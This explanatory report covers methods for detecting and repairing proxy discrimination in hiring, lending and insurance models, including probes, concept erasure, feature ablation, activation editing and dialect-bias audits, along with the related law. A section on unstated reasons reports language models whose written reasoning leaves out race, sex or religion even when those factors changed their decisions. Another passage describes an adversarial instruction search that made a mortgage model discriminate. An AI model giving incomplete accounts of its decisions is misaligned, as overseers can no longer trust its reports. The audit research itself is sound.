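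To measure proxy capacity, the auditor trains a second model to predict the trait from the first model's inputs and checks its accuracy on people it has not seen. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) measures proxy strength by the AUC of such a model. Weerts and colleagues suggest using the same type of model as the one under test, since a simpler one could miss patterns that the original can use. The auditor then trains another model to predict the trait from the first model's final scores alone. If the inputs predict the trait with an AUC of 0.85 and the scores with an AUC of 0.51, most of the information about the trait does not reach the score.

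High capacity is still a warning sign. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* added bias to the outcomes used for training. Unfairness was largest in the data sets whose inputs best predicted the protected trait, and two data sets with weak proxies showed no significant change even under the strongest bias. In the hiring game, managers' biased ratings would therefore do more damage if the recordings predicted the condition well.

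Swisher proposes turning capacity into a legal test. A model's classification would be presumptively discriminatory if its mutual information with a protected trait exceeded a set threshold. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I = Σ p(t, d) log₂ [ p(t, d) / ( p(t) p(d) ) ]

Here t is whether a person has the trait, d is the decision, and the sum covers every combination of the two. The test applies to the model as a whole, so a claimant would not have to isolate one input among many.

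But a single threshold would work badly for rare traits. If people with a trait pass 20 percent of the time and everyone else 50 percent, the mutual information is 0.073 bits when half of all applicants have the trait but only 0.005 bits when 2 percent do. Without a different threshold for each trait, the law would protect women far better than people with an uncommon condition.

Nirek Sharma, who works for the online lender Upstart, offers a test of single inputs that adjusts for this. It looks for the range of values in which people with the trait are most concentrated, and flags the input if their share there reaches a threshold T:

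T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

π is the share of all people who have the trait, and B is how strong the evidence has to be, expressed as a multiple of the odds. With B set at 19, T is 95 percent for a trait that half of people have and 28 percent for one that 2 percent have.

Because the test looks for the most revealing values, it also catches inputs that reveal the trait only for a few people. In one of Sharma's simulations, 91 percent of people within a narrow range of an input had the trait, yet the input's overall AUC was 0.52 and its correlation with the trait was 0.02. An auditor relying on either of those measures would have missed it. Choosing B requires judgment, and the test does not cover inputs that reveal the trait only in combination. An auditor who checks thousands of inputs also needs to correct for chance findings, a problem that Weerts and colleagues warn about in any such search.

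### Adding the trait to a regression

One way to test for proxy use is to fit two regressions and compare them. Economists Pope and Sydnor developed the approach in 2011. In the notation of the earlier insurance example, X is the suspect feature and D is the trait. L stands for factors that everyone accepts, such as a driving record:

y = a + bX + cL + error

y = a′ + b′X + kD + c′L + error

shift = b − b′

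If the coefficient of X shrinks when D is added to the regression, X was standing in for D. In the insurance example, the coefficient falls from 4 percentage points to zero, so the shift equals b. This comparison tests whether Prince and Schwarcz's definition is met, provided that y is the real outcome, which here is whether a person made a claim.

The result can be very different if y is the model's output. The insurer in the example set prices using X alone, so X explains those prices completely. Adding D to the regression therefore produces no shift, even though the insurer relies on a pure proxy. When y is an output, a shift shows that prices still differ by trait among people with the same X and the same accepted factors, which suggests that something else in the model causes the difference. An auditor who wants to know why a feature is useful therefore needs real outcomes, but an employer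 has those only for people it hired.

Huang and Hooker apply the test to prices and correct a statistical error in how auditors usually run it. Both regressions use the same prices, so b and b′ tend to be too high or too low together. The usual formula treats them as independent and so overstates the uncertainty in the shift between them. Suppose each has a standard error of 2 and their correlation is 0.95. The usual formula gives the shift a standard error of 2.8, while the correct one gives 0.6. A shift of 1.5 would then be statistically significant, but the usual formula would miss it.

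The paper tests this on quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, which the news organization ProPublica had collected for the same imaginary driver in 923 ZIP codes. The usual formula flagged none. With the correction, the shift was significant for all 34, and for 16 it exceeded a tenth of the original coefficient, the paper's minimum for a meaningful shift. Elsewhere the paper says the correction made 17 insurers' results significant, so the exact count is uncertain. The data describe neighborhoods rather than individual drivers, and the insurance industry disputes the measure of risk.

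### Searching a model for its proxies

The second method changes part of the model's calculation and records what happens to the decisions. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, treat a model as a program and examine each intermediate calculation in it, which they call a component. A component counts as proxy use if it is strongly associated with the trait and also influences the output. They define influence as a probability:

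influence = Pr[ f(x, c(x)) ≠ f(x, c(x′)) ]

f is the model, c is the component, x is one person's data, and x′ is the data of another person chosen at random. The auditor gives each person someone else's value for the component, leaves everything else alone, and counts how often the decision changes.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows why outcomes alone can mislead. A bank offers loans to keen customers in mostly white ZIP codes and to reluctant customers in mostly Black ones. If half of each group is keen, both groups get offers at the same rate, so an auditor comparing rates finds no disparity. But the bank is still using ZIP code as a proxy for race, and its offers to Black customers go to those who are unlikely to accept. An auditor who searches the program finds the ZIP code rule at once.

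The search needs the model's code, and it can miss a proxy spread across many parts that each have little influence. Datta and colleagues leave it to a person to decide whether each proxy is acceptable, for instance because of business necessity.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the method to models that compute a weighted sum, ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. A component is then any part of that sum:

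P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

association = Cov(P, D)² / ( Var(P) × Var(D) )

influence = Var(P) / Var(ŷ)

It matters to examine combinations of inputs because a model can split a proxy between them. If two identical inputs share all the weight equally, each accounts for a quarter of the variance in the score, but together they account for all of it.

Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 social and economic variables, none of which directly measured race. A component made from 58 of the variables had an association of 0.85 with the communities' racial makeup, compared with 0.73 for the best single variable. The component's influence on the model's predictions was 0.34. They also examined an approximation of the model that Chicago's police used to estimate who might be involved in a shooting. The approximation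 contained only weak proxies for race, based largely on gang membership.

More recent work has mostly refined parts of this approach, as Sharma does for capacity. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) applies formal logic to single decisions, using background knowledge about how other variables relate to the trait. It proves that if this knowledge doesn't mention the trait, there is no proxy to find. The auditor therefore has to discover a link, such as the one between uneven play and the cognitive condition, before the logic is useful.

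### Two components of the hiring game

Suppose 10,000 people play the hiring game and 200 of them have the condition. An auditor finds two components in the model. One measures how uneven a player's reaction times are, and the other measures how far the cursor overshoots its target. Each predicts the condition with an AUC of 0.80. The auditor then scrambles them one at a time, giving each player the value of another player chosen at random:

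| | Original model | Overshoot scrambled | Unevenness scrambled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions that change | – | 100 (1%) | 2,500 (25%) |
| Pass rate with the condition | 20% | 20.5% | 45% |
| Pass rate without it | 50% | 50% | 50.3% |

The two components have the same proxy capacity, but the model relies substantially on only one. The pass rates matter as much as the number of changed decisions, because scrambling a component could change a quarter of all decisions without changing the gap in pass rates between the groups. Here, scrambling unevenness reduces that gap from 30 points to about 5.

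Scrambling can create players who could not exist, such as someone with fast average reactions and another player's long pauses, and a model may behave strangely on such data. Scrambling is also hard to apply to raw recordings. Weerts and colleagues describe the same difficulty with photographs, where an auditor can change the pixels of a face but can't easily change only the skin color. In the hiring game, the auditor would need to know which features of a mouse path make up "overshoot" before replacing them.

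### What the findings would prove in court

| Finding | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the condition pass 20% of the time, others 50% | The disparity that a US disparate impact claim or a European indirect discrimination claim starts from | What causes the gap and whether the employer can justify it |
| Both components reveal the condition | Very little alone | Whether the model uses them |
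| Scrambling overshoot changes 1% of decisions | The employer's argument that this information does almost no work | Whether other components do |
| Scrambling unevenness changes 25% and nearly closes the gap | Which part of the model causes the disparity | Whether the model stays accurate without it |
| One applicant would have passed with typical reaction times | That the game screened her out because of those times | Whether her condition caused them |

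The last finding would be especially useful under the Americans with Disabilities Act, because a single applicant can bring a claim under its screen-out rule. For example, an applicant might score 62 against a cut-off of 65, but 71 when the auditor replaces her reaction times with typical ones.

These tests alone would not establish disparate treatment, because none of them shows that the employer wanted to exclude anyone. In a European direct discrimination claim, the unevenness component would meet the requirement of significant influence but not that of a near-certain link to the trait. To offer a less discriminatory alternative, a US claimant would also have to show how well the model predicts performance without the component.

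### Who can run the tests

These methods require many people's results, or at least the ability to run the model on altered data. A rejected applicant has neither and must ask a court to order the other side to provide them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the applicants requested Workday's bias-testing data and data on people who had applied for jobs with its customers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on May 29, 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

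Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the bias-testing data. Workday had stated that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice rather than business, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. Beeler also ruled that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet.

The request for the customers' data failed for a different reason. A party to a lawsuit has to produce only what it controls, and Workday had no legal right to get this data from its customers on demand. Its contracts allowed it to hand over a customer's data under a court order, but Beeler did not consider that control. The applicants had also subpoenaed some third parties, several of which replied that Workday should supply the data. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work out a solution.

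She did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it had prepared for the federal government as an employer. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so the reports are relevant to whether it knew of possible disparities. But they cover only Workday's own workforce, so an auditor could not use them to test how the software scores applicants at other companies.

Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. Companies can then look for proxies without giving claimants the results. They may still want to disclose a favorable test, for example in California, where the rules make evidence of bias testing relevant in a dispute. But relying on the test in court could waive the privilege.

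Outside researchers depend on vendors to share their records voluntarily. Pymetrics did so for Bommasani and colleagues, under an agreement that did not let it edit or block the results. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing records, and suggest that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act already requires of very large online platforms.

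## Testing for learned proxies inside neural networks

In the earlier audit of the hiring game, the auditor could scramble "unevenness" because the model calculated it as a separate quantity. Suppose the vendor instead feeds the raw recording of clicks and mouse positions into a neural network, so that no input has a meaningful name. If the network has learned a proxy for the cognitive condition, that proxy is a pattern in its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each player.

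The simplest such pattern is a direction. Let h be a player's activations at one layer and u a list of weights of the same length. The sum

s = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + uₙhₙ

measures how far the player lies along direction u. If s tends to be higher for players with the condition, the direction reveals the condition. The auditor has to find such a direction and then test whether the network's score depends on it.

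### Training a probe

The auditor finds the direction by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the trait from the activations. The auditor records h for players whose diagnosis they know, fits the probe's weights to best separate players with the condition from players without it, and tests the probe on other players. Training the probe doesn't change the network.

It is essential to test a linear probe on players it was not trained on, because a layer may contain thousands of numbers. If the layer has more numbers than there are training players, the probe can nearly always separate those players perfectly, whatever their labels.

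A probe can also pass this check for the wrong reason. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels, which only the probe itself can learn. They compared the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose each person plays ten rounds, and the auditor splits each person's rounds between the training and test data. The probe can then learn to recognize individuals. If it predicts the diagnosis with 90 percent accuracy but also scores 85 percent when each player is given a random label, its selectivity is only five points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that nobody can tell in such a case whether the probe found the property or exploited something spurious. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer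 ones at similar accuracy when identifying parts of speech, which is a reason to keep probes simple.

A selective probe is good evidence that a network could use a proxy for a protected trait, but not that it does, because later layers may not use the information the probe found.

### Erasing the information

One way to test whether a network uses a piece of information is to erase it and see whether the network behaves differently. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, an early language model, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used from BERT's internal representations, and repeated the process until no new probe did better than guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with 94 percent of the time before the removal.

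| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common answer | Words right after erasing the property | Words right after erasing as many random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe easily found where phrases start, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions when the word being predicted was included in the input. When the word was hidden, performance still fell by less than one point. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

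The last column is a necessary control because any damage to the activations can hurt performance. To remove another property, the grammatical links between words, the team erased 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7 percent, but erasing 738 random directions alone lowered it to 12 percent, so this comparison is not very informative.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated removals with a single calculation. It changes the activations as little as possible while making their averages equal in the two groups:

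average of h with the trait = average of h without the trait

After a trait is linearly erased from a network's internal representations, no linear probe can do better than guessing on the data used to calculate the erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor therefore learns nothing from a chance-level result on that data. A nonlinear probe may still find the trait, and so may a linear probe tested on data from new people.

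He and colleagues also prove that when a trait correlates with the outcome, erasing it across a whole population leaves a gap between people with and without the trait who have the same outcome. Suppose 20 percent of staff with the condition have high ratings, compared with 50 percent of other staff. Suppose also that after erasure, highly rated staff in each group still average ten points more than the rest of their group on some weighted sum of the activations. High ratings then add two points to the average of the group with the condition and five points to the average of the others. Because erasure has made the two averages equal, people with the condition must score three points higher on average than others with the same rating. A probe trained on people with one rating can therefore detect the condition, although a probe trained on everyone cannot. In chest X-rays, He and colleagues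 erased whether a patient had a chest tube, but a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

The same overlap makes it harder to test whether a network uses the condition. Erasing information about the condition also erases some of what predicts ratings, so a changed decision does not prove that the network relied on the condition itself. Elazar and colleagues checked for this problem by giving BERT the erased property back as an explicit label and retraining the later layers. If performance recovers, the missing property can explain the earlier drop in performance.

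### Switching off features

Erasure requires labels for who has the trait. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) relied on human judgment instead. It used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A person can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

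The team trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier could therefore get every training example right by detecting gender. The researchers found 67 features that contributed to its decisions, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the job, and switched those off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If it ignored gender, its predictions would match gender half the time.

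| Classifier | Right profession | Prediction matches gender | Right profession in the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The drop from 87.4 to 54.0 percent is strong evidence that the original classifier relied on gender. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns the method into a score that measures what share of the accuracy lost to biased training data is recovered by switching off features. In this case the score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 86 percent. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a different way of finding features on the same biographies. Accuracy was comparable in three language models, and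 the models' predictions matched gender about half the time.

The method depends on people recognizing what the features represent. They can easily spot a feature that promotes words associated with women, but they may not be able to interpret one that responds to a certain rhythm of clicks.

Features can also mix a trait with its stereotypes. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) looked for race in hospital notes, only 4.3 percent of which mentioned it. In two versions of Google's Gemma 2, a single feature in each predicted which patients were Black, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.72. It responded to "African American", but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When the researchers amplified it, the share of patients the models considered at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 and 80 percentage points. Amplifying a feature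 for white patients had little effect. Some of the rise may come from the feature's link with violence rather than with race, and the experiment can't fully separate the two.

When one model was asked to invent cases of cocaine abuse, switching the feature off lowered the share of Black patients from 88 to 46 percent. This intervention worked less well on realistic clinical tasks.

### Editing activations in hiring prompts

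In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models as résumé screeners. They changed the names on 111 real IT résumés to signal race and sex, then asked the models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

With a simple prompt, the four open models tested had racial gaps of no more than about two percentage points. Adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture, taken from its careers page, produced much larger gaps. For Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all models and prompts, gaps reached 12 points, always in favor of Black and female candidates.

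The researchers then edited the open models' activations. Using a separate set of artificial examples, they found the direction u that separates the two racial groups at each layer, scaled it to length one, and computed the midpoint b between the groups' average positions. They moved every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (s − b)u

Here s is the position of v along u. If the groups average 3 and 1, everyone's s becomes 2, whatever it was before. The edit doesn't change v in any direction perpendicular to u. The team made the same edit for sex.

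The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one point. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, so the edit didn't disable the models. The edit also removed most of the gap when the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. A college can also signal prestige or region, but the edit used a direction learned from other data about race, which suggests that the models were using the college to infer race.

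*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found the opposite combination, a strong internal signal with almost no gap in decisions. Gemma 3 assessed 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. It approved 27.1 percent of the applications with Black names and 27.3 percent of those with white names, and its decisions differed within only 22 pairs. Yet the average difference in activations between the two groups grew from layer to layer until just before the end of the network.

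The economists then added multiples of this average difference to the activations of 32 approved applications with white names. Adding 40 times the difference in the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into rejections. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect. Subtracting the difference from the activations of rejected applications with Black names rarely produced an approval. The effect was reversed in another model, Qwen 2.5, and a third, Llama 3.1, gave no reliable result. Sparse autoencoders found no feature for race in Gemma 3, so an auditor who looked only for recognizable features would have missed the signal.

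If a signal changes decisions only when someone amplifies it many times over, the model did not rely on it for these applications. But less drastic changes, such as new instructions, can make the model use it. The economists had another model search for new instructions to give the mortgage model. With the most harmful instructions it found, the mortgage model approved 37.6 percent of applicants with white names and 10.0 percent of those with Black names. These instructions never mentioned race, though they did tell the model to consider names.

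In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) repeated Karvonen and Marks's hiring task with smaller models and found a direction in the models' activations that corresponds to how expert a person seems. Shifting activations away from expertise cut one model's hiring rate from 78 to 53 percent. In a separate task, in which users asked professional questions, stating the user's race or sex moved the activations along this direction but hardly changed how complex the answers were.

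### When dialect stands in for race

Dialect is a less obvious signal of race than names, which developers know to test for. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 versions of language models, up to GPT-4, texts in African American English or standardized American English and asked about the person who wrote them. The prompts never mentioned race, and in one setting, each pair of texts had the same meaning.

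In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, the models chose conviction 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standardized English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standardized English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. When asked about African Americans directly, the newer models gave positive descriptions. Training on human feedback improved these explicit descriptions but had no clear effect on the associations with dialect.

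One likely reason is that developers had neither trained nor tested for dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that African American English makes up as little as 0.007 percent of the documents in some major datasets, and that the models used to score answers during training tend to give higher scores to standard English.

The effect persisted in models available in early 2026. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 of them, including GPT-5. On average, the models were 30.5 percentage points less likely to call someone hireable if the person's introduction was in African American English. In a separate experiment, a Black name made them 3.1 points more likely to call someone hireable. An audit that changed only names would therefore have suggested a small advantage for Black applicants and missed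 the large disadvantage for applicants who used African American English.

If a job requires standard written English, an employer might be able to justify a lower rating for professional tone, but most of the models also rated the speakers as less intelligent. The dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tried to separate race from prestige by comparing standard Nigerian English with a stigmatized Nigerian pidgin in ten open models. The models associated pidgin with negative words about tenants, neighbors and roommates. They favored standard Nigerian English over American English for tenants, but not for roommates. The researchers measured word probabilities rather than decisions, and a language model had written the Nigerian sentences. Still,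 the results suggest that race alone doesn't explain the penalty. A landlord could argue that the model reacts to prestige, which no housing law protects. A renter could still bring a disparate impact claim if the penalty fell mainly on Black applicants.

Ordinary résumé details can reveal ethnicity too. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested this with anonymized résumés. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified almost every Chinese, Malay and Tamil candidate when the résumé listed the languages they spoke. Without the languages, its overall score for ethnicity fell from 0.88 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect. The model inferred gender mostly from hobbies and activities.

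### Reasons the model does not mention

Many language models write out their reasoning before they decide, but that reasoning can omit race or sex even when they affect the decision, so these tests are still useful. Karvonen and Marks checked Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning on 63 résumés for which changing the name had changed the decision, and found no mention of race or sex as a factor. Ahsan and Wallace likewise found no mention of race in the reasoning of models whose race feature they had amplified.

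Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unstated factors. Their system has four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might influence a decision.
2. Another model rewrites applications so that each factor is present in one version and absent in the other.
3. The system compares the decisions on the two versions.
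4. It discards any factor that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. For example, across 2,500 loan applications, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a serious problem when it rejected the loan and acceptable when it approved it.

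The unstated effects of sex and race all favored women and minorities. That doesn't make them lawful, since Title VII also protects men and white applicants. The search also found factors that no one had specified in advance. Two models approved more loans when the application was written formally, and three did so when the applicant seemed proficient in English, which could be a proxy for national origin.

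To test the system, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to favor certain applicants. The system detected 85 percent of these planted biases. Its main weakness is that its rewrites can change more than the intended factor. The researchers discarded 42 percent of the suggested factors for that reason, and some flawed rewrites probably remained.

### What evaluators can learn from discrimination law

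Weerts and colleagues' legal test requires both proxy capacity and proxy use. Evaluators should also distinguish the two, because a model can contain information without relying on it. BERT contained information about phrases that it didn't need, and the mortgage model contained a signal for race that didn't affect its ordinary decisions. An evaluator who finds a trait with a probe should report that the information is present. They should say that the model relies on it only if erasing or editing it changes the model's decisions.

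Because a discrimination claim concerns the practice an employer actually used, evaluators should test the deployed decision, with the employer's own prompt, cut-off and documents. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair until the prompt included a company description, and Törnberg's results reversed when dialect replaced names. The format of the test also matters. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds stronger bias when a model compares two texts directly, as a recruiter ranking applicants might ask it to. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compares audits that show a model the same profile under four names with audits that also vary the profiles, so that the model cannot easily recognize a test. It reports that the design of an audit can affect results about as much as demographic bias does.

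Evaluators can also borrow the idea of a less discriminatory alternative and compare the model with one that works equally well without the proxy. In the experiment on professors and nurses, the edited and retrained classifier matched one trained on balanced data. But the comparison has to include cases in which the trait and the outcome don't follow the usual pattern. The original classifier would have looked excellent if tested only on male professors and female nurses. For the hiring game, the evaluator would need to include people with the condition who do the job well.

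Courts don't have to accept an employer's stated reason, and claimants can challenge it by showing how the employer treated similar people. Changing the name on a résumé and rerunning the model is a more controlled version of that comparison. The 63 résumés show why this test is needed even when the written reasoning looks sensible.

A model's stated reasoning is only partly analogous to a manager's stated reason for a decision, because courts ask what people intended and knew, while evaluators ask how a mechanism produced a result. If a manager gives a false reason, a jury may infer that the manager is hiding a forbidden motive. The same inference doesn't follow when a model leaves race out of its reasoning, because the text may not reflect the calculation that produced the decision. Finding that a model relies on race also doesn't establish what the vendor or the employer knew or intended.

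Evaluators may also have to report findings that no court would act on. Nobody could sue over the unused race signal in the mortgage model, because it changed almost no decisions, but a bank would want to know about it before rewriting the prompt.

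## Building a model that relies less on a proxy

A developer who finds that a model relies on a proxy can delete that input, but other inputs often then serve as proxies for the same trait. The developer can also train the model so that the input no longer stands in for the trait, or look for another model that predicts as well with a smaller disparity. These repairs reduce accuracy or require more data, and most of them use the protected trait, which creates legal risk.

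In the earlier insurance example, feature X predicted claims only because people with trait D were more likely to have it. Suppose now that X also raises the risk slightly by itself. Half of all customers have X, and 40 percent have D:

| | Share who have D | Claim rate with D | Claim rate without D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers with X | 60% | 22% | 12% |
| Customers without X | 20% | 20% | 10% |

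An insurer that doesn't know who has D will charge for these risks:

With X: 0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × 12% = 18%

Without X: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%

Deleting X works only if no other input resembles it. Suppose the insurer also records a feature Z, which matches X for 90 percent of customers in each half and has no effect of its own. After the insurer deletes X and retrains the model, it will charge people with Z for a 17.4 percent risk and everyone else for 12.6 percent, so four fifths of the gap remains. The insurer could delete Z too, but every deletion also discards some of what X legitimately predicts.

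### Averaging out the trait

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that removes proxy effects but keeps the contested variable. The developer includes the trait when training the model, then averages it out before using the model. In the example, a regression that includes D gives this formula, in percentage points:

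claim rate = 10 + 2X + 10D

X and D are 1 for people who have them and 0 for people who don't. The insurer then replaces each person's D with the average for all customers, 0.4:

price = 10 + 2X + 10 × 0.4

People with X now pay for a 16 percent risk, and people without it pay for a 14 percent risk. The coefficient of X is only 2 percentage points because the regression measured how much X adds among people with the same value of D.

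Lindholm and colleagues published a version for insurance in 2022 that works with models of any form. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits them with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination in this field. Their price is:

price(x) = Σ E[Y | x, d] × P(d)

E[Y | x, d] is the expected claim for someone with inputs x and trait value d, P(d) is the share of all customers with that trait value, and the sum covers every value of d. For the example:

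With X: 0.4 × 22% + 0.6 × 12% = 16%

Without X: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%

The corrected prices differ from the original ones only in their weights. A model without D implicitly weights the claim rates by the share of people with the same inputs who have D, which is 60 or 20 percent. The corrected price uses 40 percent for everyone, so X no longer affects the price by indicating who is likely to have D. The gap falls from six points to two, so four of the six points came from the proxy.

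The insurer needs to know D for the past customers in its training data, but not for new ones. Two people with the same inputs pay the same price, whether or not they have D. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that lawmakers could require firms to use models like this, which isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect variables.

The corrected prices are less accurate, because the original ones were based on the best forecasts available without D. Each customer's price is now based on a risk two points away from the original forecast. If the insurer had ignored X and had no substitute for it, everyone would have paid for a 15 percent risk, which is three points away. Pope and Sydnor's method therefore loses less accuracy here than a ban on X.

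Competition can make even a small loss of accuracy expensive. A rival that keeps the original prices can charge people without X for a 12 percent risk instead of 14. If all of those people switch, the first insurer is left with customers who pay for a 16 percent risk but have an 18 percent risk. A rule that binds every insurer would avoid this problem.

The corrected prices may also fall short of total claims. If the claim rate for people with both X and D were 30 percent instead of 22, average claims would be 17.4 percent, but the corrected prices would cover only 16.6 percent. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that an insurer can choose different weights so that prices match claims overall. In this example, the insurer would have to give D a weight of about 46 percent instead of 40.

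Averaging out the trait doesn't equalize results between people with D and people without it. Under the original prices, the risk people paid for was on average 2.5 points higher for those with D. The corrected prices reduce that difference to about 0.8 points. The rest remains because people with D are more likely to have X, which has an effect of its own. A claimant could still argue that this disparity is unjustified.

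The method would be hard to apply to the hiring game. Only three of the 200 staff in the earlier example had the cognitive condition, far too few to estimate its effect on ratings. If the condition causes slow play, and slow play lowers ratings for anyone, the corrected model would also still penalize slow players, including those with the condition. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) reviews some later methods that separate a trait's effects by causal path, but a developer first has to decide which paths are acceptable.

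The method fails when the proxy is perfect. In the earlier example of biased managers, one pattern of play completely separated minority and majority workers, so there is no data on how managers would have rated a majority worker who showed the minority pattern.

### Searching for a fairer model

Two models can be equally accurate overall but make their mistakes on different people. A developer can therefore train many models and choose one with a smaller disparity, without first working out which inputs act as proxies.

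*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) turns this search into an optimization problem. Its program looks for the linear model with the smallest gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused. The new model may not refuse more good borrowers overall than the lender's current model, or approve more people who would default. Without both limits, the program could choose a model that is just as accurate as the current one but makes costlier mistakes.

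They ran 18 audits, using three public data sets, two types of original model and three sets of lending conditions. The program found an alternative every time. In one audit, it compared people who had little credit history with everyone else. Credit history is not a protected trait, but lenders use it as a stand-in when they test their models.

| | Original model | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
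| Gap between groups in good borrowers refused | 13.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Good borrowers refused | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| Defaulters approved | 9.6% | 8.6% |

These figures overstate the alternative's advantage, because Gillis and colleagues measured it on the same data they had used to find the alternative. The improvement held up on fresh data in 15 of the 18 audits. The smallest data set left about 200 people for the search, and one alternative refused none of the good borrowers among them, while the original model refused 36.2 percent. The program had 56 features to work with, so it had very likely fitted the quirks of those 200 people.

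The program can also prove that no linear model with the same inputs does better on the same data, which could help a lender defend itself. But a neural network, or a linear model with an extra input, might do better.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine how far such searches can go. They consider three objections that a firm might raise:

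- **A trade-off between accuracy and equality is inevitable.** This is true only for very accurate models. Suppose two groups have 500 applicants each, and 300 of one group and 200 of the other would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people. Giving both groups the same approval rate means changing at least 100 of the 1,000 decisions, which leaves 90 percent accuracy. For any model less accurate than that, a set of decisions with no gap and at least the same accuracy is mathematically possible. A model that works from real inputs may not be able to produce it.
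- **Finding the least discriminatory model takes too much computation.** Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. But a firm with full information about its applicants can efficiently get very close.
- **A claimant can always produce a better model after the fact.** This objection is the strongest. A sufficiently complicated model can memorize past applicants and have perfect accuracy on one set of data and no disparity on another, yet be useless for new applicants.

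Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court should consider how an alternative model can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants, as well as how it scored on past ones. If a claimant proposes replacing a simple formula with a complex neural network, the court should be wary of a good result on old data.

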